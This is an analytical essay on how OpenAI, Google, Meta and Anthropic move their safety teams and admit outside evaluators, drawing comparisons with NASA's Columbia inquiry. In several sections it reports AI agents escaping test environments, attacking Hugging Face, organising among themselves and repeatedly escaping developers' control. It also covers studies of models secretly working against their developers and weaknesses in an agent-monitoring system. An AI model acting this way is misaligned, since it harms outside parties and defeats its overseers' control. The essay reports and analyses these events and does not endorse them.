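A visiting social scientist leaves a laboratory after a few months, but OpenAI, Google and Meta have each moved a whole safety team permanently, though not in the same direction. Such a move changes where safety staff work, or whom they answer to, while many of the people and products stay the same. Researchers could therefore treat it as a natural experiment, comparing outcomes before and after a change they did not plan.

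The effect of moving a safety team is usually hard to isolate, because companies often reorganise when a leader leaves or a new product becomes urgent, and either can affect who talks to whom. None of the three companies seems to have published data on contact between teams before and after a move, so outsiders rely mostly on announcements, leaked memos and news of departures.

### OpenAI's first three teams

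In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI set it a goal of solving the problem within four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The promise was for a fixed amount of compute, so the team's share would have fallen to 4% if OpenAI's total had grown fivefold by 2025. The promise still mattered more than a place on the organisation chart, because safety researchers need compute to run experiments on large models.

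Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI spread the remaining members across its other research groups. The company said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), he also said the company was ignoring safety in favour of building shiny products. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received its 20% of compute.

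Leike complained about resources and priorities, not a lack of contact with other researchers. Sutskever, the team's co-leader, was chief scientist, so the team started with about as close a link to research leadership as a safety team could have. But in November 2023 he took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the link may have helped the team much less after that.

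The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Miles Brundage, who led this work, left in October 2024, and OpenAI split the team's members among other teams. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also said it had become hard to publish on all the topics he thought important while working there, a problem that moving his colleagues closer to the engineers would not have solved.

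OpenAI set up a third team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Part of its job was to promote the company's mission among colleagues, much as a champion would. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026. Gizmodo reports that Achiam then became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

Former members of these teams may well have talked to engineers more after they moved, but some may have stopped doing safety work.

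### Safety under a vice-president of research

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led its alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, says her new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim. A commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, says Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Safety specialists therefore reported up through research management.

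Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". In a statement to Wired, he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen's statement is unusually useful for judging the move because in it he promises a change in decisions, the most demanding of the four outcomes in the first section. OpenAI could check this fairly easily by recording, for each release, when safety staff first saw the plan, what they asked for and what the developers changed. If safety staff typically saw plans three weeks before a launch in early 2026 and ten weeks before one in 2027, their role would clearly have started earlier. OpenAI would need to look at what the developers changed to judge whether that role had also become more direct.

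The extent of the July change is harder to determine. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had already put safety under a research lead once in the previous two years. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* relays a report by The Information that Altman had already handed oversight of safety to Chen. Intelligibberish is a weak source, but if it is right, the safety teams were already under research before July, and the change placed Glaese between them and Chen. Comparing contact between units before and after July would then miss the effect of the earlier move.

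On 21 July, 11 days after Wired reported the reorganisation, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident makes the effect of the reorganisation even harder to isolate. By mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was also introducing safeguards earlier in development.

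The earlier safeguards match what Chen had said he wanted. But the attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to introduce them regardless of whom its safety staff reported to, and so did its finding that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI said the measures were part of a tightening of standards as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack, and that explanation doesn't depend on the reporting structure either.

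The reorganisation may even have reduced contact at first. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays Wired's report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" when the escapes came to light. An engineer who used to take questions to Heidecke had to find out who now handled them. That disruption should fade within months, so an evaluation in August would probably have made the new structure look worse than it was.

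### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published this reply.

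In both accounts, senior people lead the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether the people who remain still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects who combines the results. Suppose a model scores just below the danger level for both hacking and self-improvement. Each subject leader might approve it, although a model with both abilities could be more dangerous than either score suggests. Someone therefore has to consider the two results together. The Next Web's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture, but according to OpenAI's later reply, at least Jain should see all the results.

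The Next Web also wrote that the old team "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical level, but OpenAI's written rules divided that role. In 2025, the company put safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Under its Preparedness Framework that year, the committee made recommendations and the company's leaders decided. Splitting up the Preparedness team would not by itself have removed that step, though it could have weakened the evidence the committee received. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, and by August the company was rewriting the framework.

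### Meta's move into product work

Meta set up a responsible-AI team in 2019 to look for problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most of its members to generative AI and others to the unit that builds AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the people it had moved would still support this work across the company.

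Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate its proposals at length with other parts of the company. If so, joining the generative-AI group could have helped, because a specialist might now sit beside the person who chose a chatbot's training data and no longer need a formal meeting to discuss it.

The same move could have reduced contact with the rest of Meta. Meta also uses AI to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and an expert in the generative-AI group has less reason to talk to the people who build those systems. An evaluator who looked only at generative AI might see a large rise in contact even if contact fell across the company as a whole.

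### Google moves people both ways

In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 message to employees, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that responsible-AI teams in the research division would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined a central Trust and Safety group, which was investing more in testing. Google was therefore placing some specialists near the model builders and others in a central team.

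In September 2026, Google moved about 90 people out of DeepMind. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says that DeepMind's AI responsibility team would join global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. It is not clear how many of the 90 had moved into DeepMind in 2024.

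Some members feared they would lose access to the work of the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and would no longer know which research questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google said that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This could be true, since a tester of chemical risks might learn a lot from a colleague in another responsibility team who had dealt with the same problem in a different product. But that contact is between safety specialists. Google didn't explain in that statement how the team would keep its contact with Gemini's developers, which its members were worried about losing.

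Both of the staff's fears could come true. The team could lose access to developers without gaining much freedom to criticise them. Greater distance from developers usually brings more independence, but global affairs has to defend Google to governments, so its managers could have their own reasons to dislike an alarming test result.

### Early knowledge or freedom to object

Supporters of integration argue that developers make most of the important choices long before a launch. A safety researcher who works with the training team every day can suggest removing dangerous material from the data in the first week. If a reviewer first sees the model when it is finished three months later, they can only recommend expensive retraining or a filter on its answers. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience with product teams that consulted them too late.

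Daily contact also helps specialists understand what they are assessing. An engineer might mention at lunch that a test environment has an internet connection that nobody listed on a form. The Next Web writes that central teams can become places where warnings are filed and then forgotten. Putting experts in biological or cyber risks beside the engineers would at least bring warnings to someone who could act on them.

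Supporters of independence worry that a specialist who finds a problem may have to raise it with the manager who decides on her promotion. If that manager has promised a model by June, an objection in May puts the two in conflict. She might still speak up, but even if everyone involved cares about safety, she might describe the problem more mildly or wait for stronger evidence.

Having one person in charge of both research and safety has a similar problem. The advantage is that she has to weigh a safety concern against a delay herself instead of leaving it to another department, but she can also settle the matter before the chief executive or the board knows there was a disagreement. With separate managers, the argument is slower and more unpleasant but more likely to reach them.

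Which concern matters more depends on why safety problems remain at launch. Integration should help most if engineers usually fix problems once they hear about them, but independence is more valuable if they often know about the problems and release the model anyway. A company could find out which is true by checking when someone first noticed each of its last 20 serious problems, whom they told and what happened next.

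### What investigators found at NASA

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia did something similar. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images that could have shown the damage, but managers did not obtain them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but went along with the analysis instead of questioning it. By the first section's standard, the safety staff met with others but did not change a decision.

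The Board's findings on NASA support parts of both arguments. It found that shuttle safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which weakened their independence as advisers. It also found that system safety engineering, the study of dangers in how the parts of a design work together, was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design.

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements, decide on any exceptions to them and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

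These recommendations favour independence, but they would not have sent safety staff away to write policy, because the new authority would have needed engineers who understood the shuttle in detail. The Board also admired the US Navy's nuclear-reactor programme, whose leaders encouraged minority opinions. If nobody disagreed, managers were supposed to examine the decision critically themselves. This habit doesn't depend on how an organisation is structured, though it is probably easier to keep up when objecting doesn't damage anyone's career.

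The comparison has limits. The Board studied one organisation after a disaster, when it is easier to see which warnings were important. It did not compare NASA with a similar agency that had already adopted the structure the Board recommended. AI companies also release models far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so a two-month outside check would be much harder to fit in.

The Board's method may be the most useful part for AI companies. Using emails, meeting records and interviews, the Board could trace a request from the engineer who made it to the manager who turned it down. That is much better evidence of how units interacted than anything public about OpenAI, Google or Meta.

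### Reporting line, seating and power to stop a launch

Integrating safety specialists involves at least three decisions, though companies often present it as one. A company has to decide who sets a specialist's priorities and pay, where she works and which meetings and documents she has access to, and whether anyone must listen when she says a model isn't ready.

For example, two experts in biological risks could appear in the same place on the organisation chart because both report to the head of safety. One could sit with the training team and have a written right to hold back a model until the chief executive overrules her, while the other works in another building and has no such right.

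| Change | Reporting line | Closeness to developers | Power over launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Mostly to generative AI | Probably closer for that work | Unclear |
| Google, 2024 | Some teams to DeepMind, others to Trust and Safety | Closer for those in DeepMind, according to Pichai | Google was standardising its launch requirements |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | To the vice-president of research and safety | Earlier involvement, according to Chen | A "more direct role", which is not the same as a veto |
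| Google, September 2026 | To global affairs | More distant, some staff feared | Unclear |

Public debate has mostly been about the first column, probably because reporting lines are the easiest to discover. The last column is the least clear, even for OpenAI's August 2026 decision to hold back some of its work. The Next Web notes that the company did not say who made the decision. The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI could stop work on a model, but not whether a safety specialist could.

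A company can combine these choices to get some of the benefits of both approaches. It could place specialists in training teams but have the head of safety decide their pay, and let the specialists take objections directly to the board. This wouldn't remove every pressure, since people don't like to disappoint colleagues they see every day. Kislov and colleagues had a similar worry about the English knowledge brokers.

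Resources matter too. Superalignment had a prominent leader and a clear task, but according to Leike it sometimes couldn't get the compute it needed. The Columbia investigators also looked closely at who funded NASA's safety staff. A specialist who attends the right meetings and is allowed to object can still fail because she can't run the test that would prove her point.

### Anthropic moves engineers to protective work

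Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, whereas most of the other moves brought existing safety staff closer to product or research teams or took them further away. Anthropic gave up some of its capacity to build products, which is a bigger commitment than changing who safety staff report to.

The transfer could also quickly connect product teams with protective work. If each engineer stayed in touch with four former colleagues, there would be 600 links on the first day. These would be old friendships that now linked different teams, much like the ties that new members brought to the Stanford centre. They could still be valuable, because an engineer who helped build a feature knows where it stores customers' data and whom to ask about it.

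But the links may weaken as products change and people move on. The effect also depends on whether the engineers stay in their new jobs or return to product teams after an urgent project. If they return, they might bring back better security habits, as a good champion would.

Security, reliability and privacy are also only part of safety. Better security can stop outsiders from stealing a model, and the same engineers might build stronger test environments, but a more reliable service mainly helps customers. Neither improvement is evidence that product teams have more contact with the researchers who study whether a model will deceive its users.

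### Claims about OpenAI's culture

In October 2026, David Robinson argued that OpenAI's problem was its culture. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He also criticised its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge.

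Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where several independent protections have to fail before a mistake becomes a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought that he should perhaps have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but that the company's pace made this almost impossible.

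OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses in August support the second claim, at least for that period. They don't show whether OpenAI should have acted before the Hugging Face attack, which is closer to Robinson's complaint.

He is one former employee, and others who worked on the same launches may disagree. But he was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared for releases. His criticism would still apply if safety staff and engineers talked every day, because more contact won't help much if neither side has time to act on what it learns.

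California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

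OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that don't follow its instructions or goals.

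Bonta also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company with attentive safety staff might report more incidents than a careless one, so the number is poor evidence about culture unless other companies count incidents the same way.

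California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court to order safe testing and development and make the company pay for any violations. A judge could rule on the case without deciding whether OpenAI's safety staff had too little influence, because Attorney General Rob Bonta cites the company's culture to explain the alleged violations, not as a separate legal claim.

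Even so, the case could produce better evidence about contact between safety staff and engineers than any announcement has. If it proceeds, each side will probably have to give the other relevant documents. These could include messages in which safety staff warned engineers about the test environment, or they could show that nobody asked the safety staff. But OpenAI might settle first, or the court might keep the documents confidential.

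### Departures and missing data

The departure of safety leaders doesn't necessarily show that their teams have lost influence, though people often treat it as a sign of that. OpenAI lost Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, within about two months. Its chief revenue officer and longtime operating chief also left that summer, and nobody took their departures to mean that the company no longer cared about revenue. Some safety leaders may have left in protest, while others may have wanted a new job or lost theirs in the restructuring.

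Departures can still break working relationships, especially in a group that relies on a few central people, as the Australian cancer network did. OpenAI could check how much it depended on Heidecke by counting the engineers who had contacted his team only through him. If there were many, his exit would have reduced contact between engineers and the team, even if the new reporting line was an improvement.

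Of these moves, Google's transfer in September 2026 may offer the best chance to measure an effect, because some safety researchers remained in DeepMind. Google could count each group's working discussions with Gemini's developers in the three months before the move and again a year later. Suppose discussions fell from 200 to 90 for the team that moved, and from 200 to 160 for the researchers who stayed. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says a wider reorganisation took place at the same time, and this could explain about 40 of the 110 discussions lost by the team that moved. The other 70 would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the move if contact in the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts.

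Google refused transfer requests from staff who wanted to stay. This was hard on them, but it would make this comparison more reliable. They were probably among the people who relied most on daily contact with developers. If Google had let them stay, the team that moved would have had less contact to lose, and the move would have looked less harmful than it was.

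## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its San Francisco headquarters to investigate. The researchers had no manager at OpenAI, unlike the safety staff whom OpenAI, Google and Meta moved around, but they depended on OpenAI for everything they wanted to see.

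Two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another non-profit, and worked as a METR contractor. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026).

### Six days on site

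OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice to deal with unanswered questions, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, staying until ten each night, and could read the agents' logs only there. Their study could cover only the week of the attack, although the incident had lasted about two months.

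METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models that the three used to search the logs. Their report put that cost at roughly $400,000 at list prices.

The return visits made a big difference. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A report written after the first two days would probably have been wrong about something important.

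The investigation's scope was also narrow, which more time would not have fixed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times (in a story republished by The Indian Express) that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He was more worried about the agents' access to OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI's technical report covered the full two months, but in less depth. OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it learned to support later investigations.

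The researchers were fairly free to publish. They say in their opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. That evaluation also needed less contact, since METR accessed the model over the internet and OpenAI answered a questionnaire.

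A second visit overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

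The two researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. This is probably the best evidence so far that outsiders working inside an AI company can change what its engineers do. Their work resembles the UK AI Security Institute's earlier work with OpenAI.

The visit's effect on the monitoring system is harder to judge because OpenAI was already expanding the system and might have found some of the flaws itself. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

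### Two promises of employee-like access

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted all leading developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models pursued the goals their developers intended. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

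Employee-like access is a demanding standard because employees can usually read many of their colleagues' messages, ask someone a question without telling a manager, and hear about a problem before anybody has written it down. An evaluator who could do all this would be an embedded specialist who reports to someone outside the company. In principle, the evaluator would have both the early knowledge that safety staff get from working beside engineers and the freedom to object that they get from working elsewhere.

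### Anthropic pays Accenture

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff.

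Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It is unclear how much of this will pay for evaluators. Anthropic describes the money as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety.

Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, at least at first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding.

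The two companies already did business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use its AI model, Claude. Accenture therefore has a stake in the success of the product its evaluators assess. If they reported that Claude was unsafe, some of Accenture's customers might postpone their projects, even if nobody at Anthropic complained.

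On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on how to keep embedded evaluators independent. The Straits Times reports three minimum conditions:

- AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

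*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, suggests that Accenture fails the second condition. A dedicated business group built around Claude is hard to dismiss as a minor contract, though Accenture's defenders could dispute the word "significant" because 30,000 people are less than 4% of its workforce. Accenture does not clearly fail the third condition. Anthropic can pay for an evaluation without tying the fee to the result, and there is no public sign that the fee depends on it.

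The same commercial ties could make contact between Anthropic's engineers and Accenture's evaluators easier. Many Accenture staff will already know how Claude works, and Anthropic may be more willing to show sensitive material to a business partner than to a firm it has no ties with. Frequent contact would therefore not be evidence that the evaluators were independent.

METR's independence is disputed too, although it doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, which a rule on funding can't remove.

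Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. In September, it expected to name more evaluators within weeks and said Accenture would do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

By early October, METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got out of test environments. Tom's Guide adds that METR assessed the model Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text.

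### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that the company's own checks missed. Transluce will judge the quality of the tests that OpenAI runs on models after training. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers see what happens inside a model during training.

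The table lists the terms of these agreements alongside those of Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Many of OpenAI's terms come from announcements quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and others from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and Slack is the messaging system OpenAI's staff use.

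| | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Undisclosed | Six | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Duration | Undisclosed | Four months | Undisclosed | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Undisclosed |
| Materials | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Selected models, OpenAI's tests and results, safety documents | Internal models and training runs, details undisclosed |
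| Access to employees | Direct | Those OpenAI selects; others after notice to OpenAI | Undisclosed | Researchers OpenAI approves | Undisclosed |
| Message systems | Undisclosed | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Publication | Undisclosed | Two reports | Can publish findings | Can publish, except results on internal-only models | Can publish findings |
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's right to redact | Undisclosed | Confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Confidential material |

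Anthropic's column contains a broad promise and many gaps, while OpenAI's four columns contain the limits that lawyers and security staff add when they turn a promise into an agreement. Anthropic's final terms could turn out to be similar, so the columns don't show that it has been more generous. A fair comparison would need the contract with Accenture, or at least a list of the systems Accenture's evaluators can log in to.

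OpenAI's agreements also differ from each other. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had asked to investigate internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

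Goodfire may well work most closely with OpenAI's staff, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety. Goodfire could change many of OpenAI's decisions this way without acting as an inspector. The newsletter thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. It also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

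Transluce's planned second assessment is the most relevant to how decisions change. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect its release decisions. Transluce could then check whether OpenAI delayed or altered any releases because of a bad result. Outsiders could not establish this when OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July.

The agreements are too recent for results to be due. If Transluce started on the day it signed, its six weeks would end on 28 December. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027, but Apollo had not said when it would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

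### Whom Apollo's researchers can talk to

Apollo has far more time than the Hugging Face investigators had. Six people working full time for four months would do about 500 days of work, compared with at most 18 for three people over six days. The rules on contact are therefore likely to limit what Apollo learns more than a lack of time will.

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's researchers can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the researchers, the researchers have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. They also have to send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

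Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list knows her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. She writes to someone at Apollo, who has to involve OpenAI before discussing it with her. If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo still needs either OpenAI's confirmation or a record showing that the test was never run. The information might stop at any of these stages, and the engineer knows from the start that her employer will probably learn she made contact.

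The list of approved contacts could save time, because OpenAI knows who worked on what and could send Apollo to the right person on the first day. But OpenAI might also leave out people known for complaining. Apollo can suggest names, though this helps only if its researchers have heard of the person, which is less likely without Slack access or the freedom to chat with staff.

The notice rule matters little for a routine question about how a data set works, but much more for a complaint about a manager. Apollo would probably get good answers to the questions it thought to ask, but few warnings about problems it hadn't thought of. The embedded social scientists, by contrast, could watch laboratory life and notice things they hadn't thought to ask about, such as researchers opening cupboards with contaminated gloves.

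Attestation is better justified, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a published error would harm both OpenAI and Apollo. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm what is true. It is an improvement on the summer's monitoring review, when the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something may not know whether it was serious.

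These rules would also make it easy to overstate contact. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI approves 20 employees to speak with Apollo's six researchers, which allows 120 ties. If every approved employee spoke to all six, cross-unit density would be 100%, even though no one else at OpenAI had spoken to them. OpenAI could report more informative figures, such as how many conversations Apollo had with people not on the original list and how many of Apollo's lines of inquiry began with something an employee raised.

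### Trade secrets and blind spots

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees beyond those already listed, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

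OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA. This is plausible because METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its researchers remember what they read at each company. A confidentiality agreement lets a company punish a leak, but the rival would still have the information.

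Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks the restrictions go too far. In the NPR story on Boise State Public Radio, she said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that without access to Slack, assessors can't see what employees are telling each other. The board that investigated the Columbia disaster relied on emails for much the same reason.

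Mother Jones adds that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much about what outsiders examine, or set such different terms for each outsider. In October, METR had said that outsiders running experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

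Another objection is that OpenAI's assessors mostly study its models, while Amodei also wanted evaluators to check the company. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could carry out its agreement well without ever asking whether managers had ignored a warning. The newsletter also quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who considers the agreements a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

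Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects trade secrets as a reason to limit outsiders' access. She told The New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about intellectual property. The comparison is fair up to a point, but governments can require inspections in those industries, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can change or end an arrangement they chose to offer. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that their work depended on "strong working relationships with companies".

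Secrecy is a good reason for OpenAI to make evaluators use company devices and to remove technical details from a public report, but a much weaker reason to require notice before an unlisted employee can talk to Apollo. Apollo's researchers can already read training code and query unreleased models. If they heard that a team had skipped a test, they would learn little that a competitor could use. OpenAI could keep a record of such conversations without telling managers, for example by sending the notices to someone outside the research division who must keep the names confidential.

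### The dismissal of three safety employees

OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team about six weeks before it announced its four assessors. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

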